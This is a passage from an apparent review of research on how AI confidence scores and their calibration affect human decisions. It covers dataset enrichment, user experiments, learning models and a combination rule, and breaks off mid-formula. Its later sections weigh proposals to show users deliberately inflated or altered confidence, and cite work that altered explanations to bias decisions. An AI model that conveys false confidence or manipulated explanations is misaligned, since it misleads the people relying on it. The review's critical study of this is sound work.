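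Temperature scaling is also the wrong correction for selection, because it multiplies the log-odds, while selection adds the same amount to them at every level of confidence. Raising the disease frequency from 1% to 50% adds about 4.6 to the log-odds of disease. Platt scaling can account for this shift because it includes an added constant, and researchers who know both frequencies can subtract the 4.6 before the model goes to a clinic.

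Another solution is to weight the images while fitting. *Generalisability of an adult-trained AI model to paediatric coeliac disease diagnosis* used a set with extra coeliac cases to recalibrate a model that reads scanned tissue slides. It weighted each case by the inverse of its chance of being in the set, to match the frequency expected in routine practice. The weights make the fit less stable. In the 1% example, each healthy image would count as much as 99 diseased ones, so one odd healthy image could shift the fit substantially. Researchers also need to know how likely each kind of image was to enter the set, which is easy to record during selection but often impossible to work out later.

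An experimenter using an enriched set can show participants either probabilities calibrated for the population or probabilities corrected for the set. The population probabilities are the ones a clinic would see, but they are miscalibrated for the images in the study. Correcting them fixes this, but participants then get better calibrated advice than they would if the same model went into use uncorrected. The corrected probabilities are better for studying how people respond to calibrated advice, with the correction fitted on other images chosen in the same way.

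## How overconfident and underconfident predictions affect users

Someone who sees a model's answer and its confidence has to decide whether to take that answer or keep their own. An obvious way is to compare the displayed confidence with how sure they feel. Users who do this will take the model's answer too often if it is overconfident (over-reliance) and keep their own too often if it is underconfident (under-reliance).

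### When miscalibration changes a decision

Suppose a user knows how often their own answers are right, and takes the model's answer whenever its displayed confidence is higher than that rate. The table shows the results of this rule on three groups of 100 pictures.

| Model's confidence | Model right | User right alone | What the user does | Final right answers | With calibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
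| 90% | 65 | 75 | Follows the model | 65 | 75 |
| 60% | 85 | 70 | Keeps their own answers | 70 | 85 |
| 95% | 85 | 70 | Follows the model | 85 | 85 |

The user gets 10 fewer answers right in the first row because the model is overconfident, and 15 fewer in the second because the model is underconfident. The model in the third row is also overconfident, by 10 points, but this does no harm because the user should follow it anyway.

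Miscalibration changes the user's decision only when the user's own confidence lies between the model's displayed confidence and its real accuracy. A wider gap makes this more likely and increases the average loss of accuracy when it happens. If users' own confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and the model's displayed confidence and real accuracy are both in that range, the average loss of accuracy across all decisions is the square of the gap. A gap of 10 percentage points (0.1) lowers accuracy by 1 point (0.01), and a gap of 20 points lowers it by 4.

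*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) cites earlier work in which the difference between the AI's confidence and the person's own drove decisions to take its advice. In the paper's own experiment, the surer people initially were of an answer, the less likely they were to change it. *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* describes underconfidence in oneself as a known cause of following an AI too readily.

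Real users depart from the simple rule in at least two ways. They may misjudge how often they themselves are right, and they may not treat a displayed 80% as an 80% chance. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that calibrating a model brought people's decisions closer to its predictions only when the probabilities were also adjusted for how people perceive them.

### Ten points too high or too low

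The most direct test of miscalibration on images was a pair of online experiments, each with 126 people, in which participants decided whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working without help were right about 65% of the time. After giving a first answer, participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, shown as a percentage and as a position on a coloured bar, and could then change their answer.

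The AI was a simulation, with every answer and confidence score fixed in advance. It was right on 70% of the photographs for everyone, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third. Individual scores varied by up to 15 points around these averages. Each group had 42 people, who each judged 10 practice photographs and then 30 that counted.

In the first experiment, participants never learned which answers were right. Those with the overconfident AI switched to its wrong answers more often than those with the well-calibrated AI. Those with the underconfident AI more often failed to take its right answers. Both groups gained less accuracy from the advice than the well-calibrated group did.

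Participants also found it hard to recognise that the AI was miscalibrated. After the practice photographs, they rated their trust in its predictions at 4.99 out of 7 if it was underconfident, 5.17 if it was well calibrated and 5.22 if it was overconfident. These differences could easily be due to chance. Without feedback, participants could only compare the AI's answers with their own, and all three AIs were equally accurate.

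The researchers defined calibration by the averages alone, so their "well-calibrated" AI had average calibration but not necessarily confidence calibration. This definition suits an experiment about the general level of confidence, because adding 10 points to every score leaves discrimination unchanged. Differences between the groups should therefore reflect the level of confidence, provided the scores followed the same pattern in each group.

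### Telling users about the problem

The second experiment tested whether people would be misled less if they knew their AI was miscalibrated. The researchers told new participants whether their AI was "unconfident", "well-calibrated" or "overconfident", and illustrated the term with numbers. After each of ten practice photographs, participants also learned whether their final answer was right, and after the last one they learned how accurate they and the AI had been. Most of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the miscalibration, but it still made their decisions worse.

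| Second experiment | Underconfident AI | Well-calibrated AI | Overconfident AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Adoption rate (switching to the AI's answer) | 45% | 59% | 46% |
| Misuse rate (switching to its wrong answers) | 32% | 29% | 32% |
| Disuse rate (not switching to its right answers) | 80% | 73% | 80% |
| Gain in accuracy from advice | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

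The high disuse rates fit the other figures only if they include photographs on which the participant had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. If so, a typical participant with the well-calibrated AI switched to about 5.7 right answers and 2.6 wrong ones over the 30 photographs. With the overconfident AI, the numbers were 4.1 and 2.8, so most of the loss in accuracy came from rejecting good advice.

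The warning reduced over-reliance on the overconfident AI, with participants switching to its wrong answers significantly less often than in the first experiment. But they also missed more of its right answers, as the disuse rate rose from 73% to 80%. These changes roughly cancelled out, so the gain in accuracy was about the same as before. The two experiments had separate participants, which makes this comparison less reliable than those within each experiment.

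Telling people that the underconfident AI was miscalibrated had no significant effect on their behavior. This is harder to explain, because they were told that the AI's confidence was lower than its accuracy, with the example of an AI that reports 70% confidence but is right 90% of the time. Taken literally, this should have led them to accept more of the AI's answers. Instead, they trusted its predictions less than participants with the well-calibrated AI did, although both AIs were right equally often.

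The researchers suggest that people judge an AI as they would a colleague, so an overconfident one seems arrogant and an underconfident one seems unskilled. The wording may have contributed, since "unconfident" sounds like a criticism. Under the simple comparison rule, a 10-point error should lower accuracy by about 1 point, but the groups with miscalibrated AIs gained 4.5 and 5.5 points less than the group with a well-calibrated AI. With only 42 people in each group, these differences are imprecise, but they fit a general loss of trust better than a misreading of individual scores.

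The practice session may have been too short for participants to learn how to adjust. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) found that people could learn to correct for misleading confidence through repeated experience. If a developer knows that a model's confidence is 10 points too high on average, though, lowering it before users see it is simpler than warning them. The researchers likewise regard better calibrated scores as the fundamental solution and warnings as a stopgap.

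### Logic puzzles and the meaning of "calibrated"

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. In its experiment, 184 people tried to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After answering, they saw an AI's suggestion labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could revise their answer. The AI was again simulated, and was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, while people in a pilot study had been right on only about 26%.

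The AI's advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points (95% interval 18 to 23) when the AI's confidence was calibrated, by the study's definition, but by only 2 points (0 to 4) when it was miscalibrated.

The researchers also measured two biases. Automation bias is the tendency to follow wrong advice. They measured it among people who began with the right answer, as the ratio of how often they gave it up to how often they kept it. Conservatism bias is the tendency to reject right advice. They measured it among people who began with the wrong answer, as the ratio of how often they kept it to how often they accepted the correction. For both measures, a value of 1 means that the harmful and helpful responses were equally common.

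| AI's advice | Automation bias | Conservatism bias |
|---|---|---|
| "Calibrated" | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| "Miscalibrated" | 0.46 | 6.29 |
| High confidence | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium confidence | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low confidence | 0.14 | 5.96 |

Both biases were stronger with "miscalibrated" advice, but conservatism bias was much stronger than the other. People usually kept a correct answer even when they saw a wrong suggestion with high confidence, while those with a wrong answer usually rejected a correct suggestion with low confidence. Most people got these puzzles wrong on their own, so they also had more chances to reject a good correction than to abandon a correct answer.

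These figures measure calibration less well than they appear to. Fregosi and colleagues call a single answer calibrated if it is right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it is wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. But calibration is a property of a group of answers. Suppose a model's "high" means 80% and its "low" means 40%, and it gives 100 answers at each level. If it is perfectly calibrated, 20 of its high-confidence answers will be wrong and 40 of its low-confidence answers will be right. Under the researchers' definition, all 60 would be miscalibrated.

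In the experiment's eight "calibrated" puzzles, the AI's confidence was high on every right answer and low on every wrong one, and in the seven "miscalibrated" puzzles this pattern was reversed. The experiment therefore compares confidence that points towards the right answers with confidence that points away from them. A model could avoid "miscalibrated" answers completely only by always following the pattern in the "calibrated" puzzles, which is perfect discrimination. The paper equates miscalibration with poor metacognitive sensitivity, the psychologists' term for poor discrimination.

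The definition also makes some rows of the table similar. Automation bias concerns only wrong advice, which is "miscalibrated" exactly when its confidence is high, so the value is 0.46 in both rows, with the same interval. Conservatism bias concerns only right advice, which is "miscalibrated" exactly when its confidence is low, and the values are again close (6.29 and 5.96). The experiment does show that people follow confident advice more readily than unconfident advice, which helps them when the confident advice is right and hurts them when it is wrong.

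Even this comparison is imperfect, because the different kinds of advice came with different puzzles, and everyone saw them in the same order. Automation bias was lowest at medium confidence, whereas it would have fallen between the values for low and high confidence if reliance simply rose with confidence. This suggests that the particular puzzles mattered too. The researchers acknowledge that the fixed order and differences in difficulty may have affected the results.

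Participants rated the "calibrated" advice as slightly more useful, at 2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale. The researchers suggest that people sensed the mismatch between confidence and correctness without being told about it. But the ratings depended much more on how confident the advice was, with high-confidence advice rated 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. A slightly larger share of high-confidence answers among the "calibrated" ones would produce the same difference.

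### Showing the confidence of real classifiers

Researchers can set a simulated AI's confidence as they like, but a real classifier's mistakes and confidence scores follow patterns that a simulation may not reproduce. In a 2023 experiment, Tejeda Lemus and colleagues used three real classifiers and tested whether people did better when they saw the classifiers' confidence.

The 135 participants each sorted 192 photographs with varying amounts of visual noise into 16 categories. They classified each photograph once alone and once after seeing advice from one of three versions of the same network. The weakest version had no extra training on noisy images and was less accurate than people. The middle version had a little extra training and was about as accurate as people, and the strongest had more and was more accurate. Some participants saw only the network's top answer, highlighted in green.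 Others saw its confidence in every category, with darker green for higher confidence.

| Network | Effect of showing confidence on the odds of a right final answer | Effect on the odds of changing the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| About as accurate | No significant effect | 41% higher |
| More accurate | 14% higher | 30% lower |

These changes in odds have modest effects on accuracy. If people would be right 70% of the time without seeing the network's confidence, showing it would lower their accuracy to about 64% with the weakest network and raise it to about 73% with the strongest. Advice improved average accuracy in every condition, so showing the weakest network's confidence reduced the benefit of its advice but did not eliminate it.

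Miscalibration is a plausible reason for the harm. The weakest network had the highest calibration error, and the researchers suggest that its confidence misled people. It was trained only on ordinary photographs, so it could easily have been overconfident on noisy ones, which would explain why people changed their answers too often. The researchers also suggest that low confidence from the strongest network alerted people to doubtful answers, so those who were already sure of their own answers could ignore bad advice.

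The experiment can't confirm this explanation because the weakest network was also the least accurate, and the researchers say they could not separate the two effects. Besides confidence, the display also showed participants the network's second and third choices, and they might have switched to one of those. A higher rate of switching therefore doesn't necessarily mean more people accepted the network's first answer.

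The results also don't imply that people follow an AI blindly. In their earlier study of noisy photographs, Tejeda Lemus and colleagues found no automation bias. Participants in the 2023 experiment saw the correct answer after every photograph, so they could learn how far to trust the network. People without that feedback might be easier to mislead.

### The user's own certainty

A model's confidence can also change how sure users feel about their final answer, even when the answer stays the same. A doctor who feels certain is less likely to order another test or ask a colleague.

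Taudien, Fügener and colleagues, in *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making* (2022), studied this with the 100 ImageNet pictures that Inception v3 classified with 77% accuracy. They randomly assigned 458 people to classify the pictures without advice, with the network's answer, or with its answer and its certainty. The network's certainty and the participants' were both expressed on a four-point scale from "uncertain" (1) to "certain" (4).

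People's average certainty was 3.34 without advice, 3.55 with the network's answer, and 3.42 with both its answer and its certainty. Some of the increase was reasonable, because advice also made people more accurate. The researchers therefore estimated the effects separately for right and wrong final answers. Their estimates imply the following averages.

| What participants saw | Certainty when wrong | Certainty when right | Difference |
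|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 2.96 | 3.52 | 0.56 |
| Network's answer | 3.23 | 3.63 | 0.40 |
| Network's answer and certainty | 2.88 | 3.55 | 0.67 |

Seeing only the network's answer made people more certain, especially when they were wrong. Also showing the network's certainty reversed most of this effect, making people much less certain of their wrong answers and only slightly less certain of their right ones. Taudien and colleagues conclude that advice alone can increase overconfidence and that showing the AI's certainty can reduce it.

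The last column is also evidence about discrimination. People's certainty separated right answers from wrong ones less well when they saw only the network's answer, and better when they also saw its certainty. A verbal scale can't establish calibration in the strict sense, since "rather certain" doesn't correspond to any particular percentage. Wrong answers are also hard to compare across the groups. People who see advice correct some of their mistakes, so their remaining errors probably include more of the pictures that the network also got wrong. On those pictures, the network's agreement would make people more certain of a wrong answer.

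Users' certainty also depended on how certain the network was. Among people who answered correctly, seeing that the network was "uncertain" lowered their certainty by about 0.55 compared with seeing its answer alone, while seeing that it was "certain" raised it by about 0.10. In a randomised experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025, *As Confidence Aligns*) also found that people's confidence in themselves moves towards the AI's.

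A model's confidence can influence a person's own confidence, which complicates comparing the two. If an overconfident model makes people surer of themselves, they may become overconfident even in answers they reached without it. Taudien and colleagues tested only one network and did not vary its calibration, so the benefit of showing its certainty may not extend to a badly calibrated network.

Taudien and colleagues note that, in the same experiment, showing the network's certainty also made people less willing to accept its suggestions, including correct ones. In the noisy-image experiment, people changed their answers less often when they could see the strongest network's confidence. In both cases the AI performed better than the people it advised, and seeing its uncertainty made them more cautious about following it. This caution improved accuracy on the noisy images, but it does not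 always help when the AI is usually right.

### When users notice overconfidence

In *Are you sure about that?*, Capiola, Harris and colleagues (2025) varied the accuracy and confidence of the models that people used in an online image classification task. The effect of accuracy depended on confidence. In most cases, models with high confidence and low accuracy led to worse performance and slower decisions, and participants trusted them less.

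The drop in performance matches the city-photo experiments, but the drop in trust seems to conflict with the first of them, where people trusted the overconfident AI as much as the others. One possible reason is that participants in the study by Capiola and colleagues each worked with several models and could compare them, while those in the city-photo experiments each had only one. Low accuracy also gives people more errors to notice. The overconfident AI in the city-photo experiments was as accurate as the others, so participants could have told it apart only by its confidence.

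Users don't always perform better when they trust a model more. In a related study, *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) had people monitor poorly performing image classifiers. When a model appropriately gave low confidence to images of a kind it had never learned to classify, people thought better of how it worked and decided faster, but performed worse.

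### Images, puzzles and simulated models

The experiments differ in the task, the kind of AI and what the researchers changed, so they support different conclusions.

| Experiment | Task | AI | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| City photographs | Images | Simulated | Average confidence, with accuracy fixed |
| Fregosi and colleagues | Logic puzzles | Simulated | Whether high confidence came with right or wrong answers |
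| Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, 2023 | Noisy images | Real classifiers | Accuracy, and whether people saw confidence |
| Taudien and colleagues | Images | Real classifier | Whether people saw its answer and its certainty |
| Capiola and colleagues | Images | Classification models | Accuracy and confidence |

The city-photo experiments are the best evidence that overconfidence causes over-reliance and underconfidence causes under-reliance, because they varied the AI's confidence while keeping its accuracy the same. But they tested only 10-point errors in the confidence of a simulated AI, on a task with three possible answers and little at stake. The much larger effect in the puzzle experiment is mainly evidence about discrimination, and it may not carry over to images, where people can often check a suggestion by looking again.

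The experiments with real classifiers show that displayed confidence affects both users' decisions and their certainty, but they don't isolate the effect of miscalibration. A more direct test would show several groups the same images and the same answers from a real classifier, and vary only the displayed confidence between groups, which is easy to do with temperature scaling.

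## Whether users can correct for miscalibration and whether distortion can help

A calibrated 80% can still mislead a user who doesn't read it as four chances in five. People can also learn to discount a miscalibrated number. Some researchers suggest that a developer could deliberately miscalibrate the displayed probability to offset users' misreading.

### Learning to read a miscalibrated model

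In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers gave each of 200 people an AI with one of four confidence patterns. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, saw which colour the AI picked as the most common and how confident it was, and judged whether the AI was right. They learned the answer immediately. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants had no evidence of their own, and the AI's accuracy was 50% in every group. Participants could therefore beat chance only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

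| Confidence pattern | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

The overconfident AI's confidence was about 18 points too high on average, but people ended up judging it as well as they judged the standard AI. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end.

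The standard AI's average confidence matched its accuracy, but it wasn't calibrated at each confidence level. The distributions behind the experiment imply that when it showed 60%, it was right about 96% of the time. So the gains in accuracy mainly show that people can learn at which confidence levels to accept or reject the AI's answers, which is easier than learning how often the AI is right at each level.

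Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a linear-in-log-odds model. It assumes that people turn the displayed confidence c into a perceived chance v that the AI is right:

logit(v) = b + w × logit(c)

Here b is baseline trust and w is sensitivity to the displayed confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the displayed confidence at face value. On average, participants began with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they treated a displayed 50% as 65% and a displayed 90% as 89%.

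After each trial, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of learning from surprise, updates both numbers. With g equal to 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong,

new b = b + (learning rate for b) × (g − v)

new w = w + (learning rate for w) × (g − v) × logit(c)

The learning rates differ depending on whether the AI was right or wrong. Suppose the overconfident AI shows 90% and is wrong. The participant had expected it to be right with probability 0.89, so the error is −0.89. With the rates estimated for that group (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w), b falls to 0.19 and w to 0.59. The participant will then read 90% as 82% instead of 89%, and 50% as 55% instead of 65%. By the end, b in this group had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to about 2.8. These averages imply that people accepted answers shown with more than about 66% confidence, while the ideal threshold was 73%.

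The reversed pattern was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants failed to learn, meaning they were right on no more than 60% of trials 31 to 50. Fewer than 15% failed in each of the other groups. The non-learners' final sensitivity was close to zero on average, so they had stopped following the AI's confidence but had not started to use it in reverse. A real classifier is unlikely to have reversed confidence on ordinary images, but it could on a set selected to include images it gets wrong with high confidence and images it gets right with low confidence.

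Conditions in the experiment were unusually good for learning, because feedback was immediate and confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.99). With a more typical model, a user would need far more experience. If a model is right on 77% of images, a user would have to check about 140 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 10 points between confidence and accuracy. Without feedback, few people notice such a gap. In the first city-photo experiment in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised the problem.

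Users with their own evidence can catch particular mistakes more easily, but they also have more to learn. A user with three levels of confidence in their own answer and 11 possible displayed AI confidence levels has 33 combinations to learn about. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) prove that for yes-or-no decisions, in the hardest cases, a learner's loss over T decisions, compared with someone who already knows the best rule, grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T). Here H and B are the numbers of human and AI confidence levels. Going from one human level to three multiplies this minimum by about 1.7.

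### The argument for distorted confidence

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that a developer can sometimes help users by showing them a miscalibrated number. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The purpose of advice is to make the person's final answer more accurate.
2. People don't give advice the weight that its accuracy deserves.
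3. The way they respond to a given display is predictable.
4. A developer can therefore choose the display that should lead to the best final answers, even if it is not calibrated.

To support the second premise, they collected answers to 32 two-choice questions for each of four tasks. Participants had to identify the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in an online comment, or a person's income level from census data. They marked their answer on a sliding scale between the two options, saw the advice marked on the same scale, and could then change their answer. The "AI" advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated (ECE of 0.074). Participants knew that the advice was about 80% accurate but got no feedback on individual questions.

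| Task | People alone | Advice alone | People with advice | Share of answers people moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 90.1% | 75.5% | 52% |
| City photographs | 70.7% | 87.5% | 77.1% | 56% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | 76.1% | 35% |
| Incomes | 70.1% | 78.1% | 73.6% | 48% |

The advice-alone column leaves out a little random noise that the researchers added to the advice in this round. Even allowing for this noise, people gained much less on the two image tasks than they would have by copying the advice.

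For the third premise, the researchers trained two small neural networks on these responses. One predicted whether a person would change their answer, with an AUROC above 0.81 for new participants. The other predicted by how much, and explained 73% of the variation. The inputs included the first answer, the advice, and personal details such as age and education.

They then looked for the best display of the form

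logit(displayed confidence) = α × logit(calibrated confidence) + β

This distortion never changes the recommended answer. Increasing β raises the minimum displayed confidence. With α and β both equal to 1, for example, the displayed confidence never falls below 73%, a calibrated 60% appears as 80%, and a calibrated 80% appears as 92%. The version that performed best in simulation had a large β, so it showed fairly high confidence even for doubtful answers.

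In the main test, the researchers recruited 50 new people in the United States for each task and randomly gave each person the original or the distorted display. Accuracy improved more with the distorted display on nearly all the tasks. When they tried the same distortion in the United Kingdom, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on city photographs. Across both countries, the improvement in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

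### Why the distortion worked

A follow-up with 100 people on the painting task suggests a simple explanation. It added two displays in which the marker always sat at the same distance from the midpoint, so they didn't show which answers were doubtful.

| Display | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.0% | 79.2% | 19.0 points |
| Fitted distortion | 69.9% | 82.7% | 28.5 points |
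| Always halfway to certain | 63.2% | 79.8% | 26.5 points |
| Always 95% of the way to certain | 70.3% | 81.5% | 29.1 points |

The adjusted gain gives equal weight to 21 levels of initial response, to allow for differences between the groups. By that measure, a display fixed near certainty did as well as the fitted one. Vodrahalli and colleagues still prefer the fitted version because it led people to move their answers more often. But if a constant display works as well, most of the benefit probably came from pushing people towards advice that was much better than their own judgement. Even with the fitted distortion, people remained about seven points less accurate than the advice alone.

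This also helps explain why overconfidence was harmful in the city-photo experiments. There, the AI was only slightly more accurate than people, so they could gain little by following it indiscriminately. In the first experiment, advice raised accuracy by 11.9 points when the AI was well calibrated on average, but by only 7.2 points when it was overconfident. In the tests by Vodrahalli and colleagues, the advice was about 17 to 26 points more accurate than people on the two image tasks, so people had much more to gain by following it.

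### Adjusting for how people perceive probabilities

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, by Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, takes its correction from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. In that theory, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The weight w(p) that a person gives to a stated probability p is

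w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

The researchers set γ to 0.71, an estimate for Americans from an international survey. They then used an approximate inverse of the formula to display a number that should feel like the calibrated one.

| Calibrated probability | Weight people give it if shown as it is | Number shown after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 13% |
| 50% | 46% | 56% |
| 80% | 68% | 94% |
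| 90% | 79% | 99.8% |

The approximation overshoots at high probabilities, and above about 91% it gives values over 100%. An exact inverse would show 80% as about 91% and 90% as about 97%.

The study used weather and loan records instead of images. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts for 20 days and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people rated 20 loan applications before and after seeing a model's estimated chance of repayment. Each person saw one of five versions of the predictions: uncalibrated or calibrated, each with or without the prospect-theory correction, or a control with corrected probabilities but random outcomes.

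Calibration reduced the model's ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but it hardly changed the correlation between the predictions and people's ratings. The researchers attribute this to people acting on the probability they perceive, which calibration doesn't correct. In both experiments, adding the prospect-theory correction to the calibrated model significantly raised the correlation. People reported trusting the random control least, and their trust in the other versions didn't differ significantly.

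A stronger correlation doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, and the study did not report whether people cancelled on the right days or approved the right loans. The correction also pushes probabilities towards 0% and 100%, which could raise the correlation by itself if people tend to answer "definitely" or "definitely not". The random control doesn't rule this out, because its participants also saw the forecasts fail repeatedly. Calibration also couldn't have helped much, since the original model was off by only 6 to 9 points on average.

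Prospect theory's weights describe how people choose, which may differ from what they believe. A person can understand that 80% means four times in five and still act cautiously. If so, raising the displayed number to 94% overrides their attitude to risk instead of correcting a misreading.

### Whose misreading should the display correct?

A distorted display can work only as well as its model of how users interpret probabilities, and the available models give different estimates. The prospect-theory formula implies that people treat a displayed 80% as 68%, while Li and Steyvers's estimated starting values imply that their participants read it as 83%. A developer who relied on the formula would display 80% as 94%, correcting an underestimate those participants weren't making. The tasks were different, which may explain the gap, but a developer entering a new field would not know which result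 applies.

People also differ in how they read the same confidence level, so no single correction suits everyone. In the experiment by Li and Steyvers, initial sensitivity averaged 0.69, with a standard deviation of 1.8. With average baseline trust, someone one standard deviation above the mean would read 80% as 98%, while someone one standard deviation below would read it as 28%.

A smaller difference between users can be enough for the same distortion to help one and harm another. Suppose Ann and Ben are each 70% confident and right 70% of the time. Ann follows a model only if its confidence is at least 10 points above her own, and Ben follows it whenever its confidence is higher than his. Adding 10 points to every displayed number corrects for Ann's reluctance, because she now follows the model when it is right 75% of the time. But when the model is right only 65% of the time, the display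 shows 75%, so Ben follows it even though he is more likely to be right.

Vodrahalli and colleagues argue that a developer who knew exactly how a person uses advice could correct for that person's bias, which might mean lowering the displayed confidence instead of raising it. They acknowledge that nobody knows this exactly, and propose that the correction account for uncertainty about users. But if corrections were personal, two radiologists looking at the same scan could see different numbers from the same model and reasonably conclude that one of the numbers was wrong.

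### What happens when users adapt

The display is fitted to how users responded in the experiment, but with feedback they may learn to discount it. Li and Steyvers' participants largely corrected for a shift of about 18 points within 50 trials. A developer could respond by inflating the display further, but users could adapt again. Swaminathan and Danks (2024), in *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation*, describe this kind of escalation, in which an AI compensates for its user and the user compensates in return. They warn that users who discover the adjustment may stop using the AI.

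Users' adaptation to a distorted display is not always a problem, because experienced users can recover the calibrated value if each one has its own displayed value. They can't do this, however much feedback they get, if the display is fixed near certainty. They also can't distinguish calibrated values above 91% under the prospect-theory correction if the developer caps it, because those values all appear as 100%.

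Vodrahalli and colleagues list user adaptation as a limitation of their study. Many users never get feedback, so they have little chance to adapt, but they also have no way to notice if the correction has stopped suiting them.

The way an AI's prediction is displayed can also change people's confidence in their own judgements. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed a type of immature cell linked to cancer. They first made 100 judgements with correct answers as feedback, then another 100, seeing a classifier's prediction after each one. The classifier was about 94% accurate. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy, another saw calibrated versions, and a third saw only the label. All three groups then judged new pictures without help.

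Only people who had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their ECE fell by about 0.046 because they gave fewer extreme answers. They did not learn to tell which cells were difficult, and their accuracy improved no more than the other groups' did. The novices started out far too certain, and the probabilities from a calibrated but highly confident model were no example of suitable caution.

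This distortion goes in the opposite direction to the one that helped people judge paintings. Displaying inflated AI confidence may improve users' immediate answers. But it may also make them overconfident, because people's self-confidence moves towards the AI's, as Li and colleagues found. Noti and Donahue (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, find a similar conflict in theory between helping people decide with their current understanding and teaching them to decide better later.

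### Honesty

The most serious objection to deliberate distortion is that it misleads people. A display that shows 94% confidence when the model is right 80% of the time misstates the model's accuracy, even if it leads to a better decision. Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that in their experiments "the AI can mislead the user", and say that their methods aren't currently suitable for practical use. Anthropic instructs its AI model Claude to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has, in guidance quoted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026). *Position* (2026) argues that honesty should be a constraint on AI systems, so that good results can't justify inflated confidence.

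The best defence of distortion is that an accurate number can leave a false impression. If a user treats 80% as 68%, showing 94% might give them a truer picture of the model. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe the adjustment as a possible nudge that helps people understand what the number means. Swaminathan and Danks think it can even be permissible to compensate for users' behaviour without telling them. Their conditions include good evidence that the behaviour harms someone, a justified belief that a reasonable person in that position would consent in advance, and using the smallest adjustment that achieves the goal. But they think designers should not deceive people if they can reach the goal another way.

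There will often be an alternative to distortion. In the painting task, participants knew roughly how accurate the advice was, but nobody told them that people working alone were right only 64% of the time. That true comparison might have persuaded them to follow the advice more often, although the researchers did not test this.

The defence also assumes that people respond to a number only intuitively, but many also use it in other ways. In the earlier skin lesion example, a model gives a 12% chance of melanoma, and the doctor should take a biopsy if the chance is above 10%. The prospect-theory correction would display 12% as 6%, so a doctor who compared the displayed figure with the threshold would send the patient home without a biopsy. The altered number could cause similar errors when a doctor writes it in a patient's record, compares it with another model's, or passes it to a colleague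 who reads probabilities differently.

A model of how users respond can also be misused, because it can serve any goal. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used one to alter the explanations that accompanied an AI's recommendations on four tasks with text or tabular data. Explanations altered to increase accuracy improved people's decisions on three of the tasks. Those altered to introduce bias made decisions significantly less fair on three tasks by at least one measure. People rated both kinds of altered explanations as no less transparent or useful than genuine ones.

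A developer can avoid much of this by keeping the calibrated number and adding a separate, clearly labelled recommendation, such as "on pictures like this, the model is right more often than most people". *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* similarly proposes that, in teaching, the calibrated probability should stay available and the purpose of any altered signal should be stated. If people still misread the calibrated number, the developer can change the wording or the training without making the number false.

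## Combining a model's probabilities with a human's label

A formula can weigh a model's answer against a person's, instead of leaving that to the person. The person labels the picture without seeing the model's output, and the formula combines that label with the model's probabilities, treating the probabilities as accurate.

### The combination rule

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, derive a rule for one person, who gives only a label h, and one model, which gives a list of probabilities m. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the picture belongs to category y, given both:

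P(y | h, m) = P(h | y, m) × P(y | m) / P(h | m)

If the model is calibrated, P(y | m) is just the probability it gave to y. The term P(h | y, m) is harder. It is the chance that the person would give this label to a picture of y on which the model produced exactly this output, and a model may never produce the same list twice. The rule therefore assumes conditional independence: among pictures of the same true category, the model's output carries no information about which label the person will give. P(h | y, m) then becomes P(h | y), and

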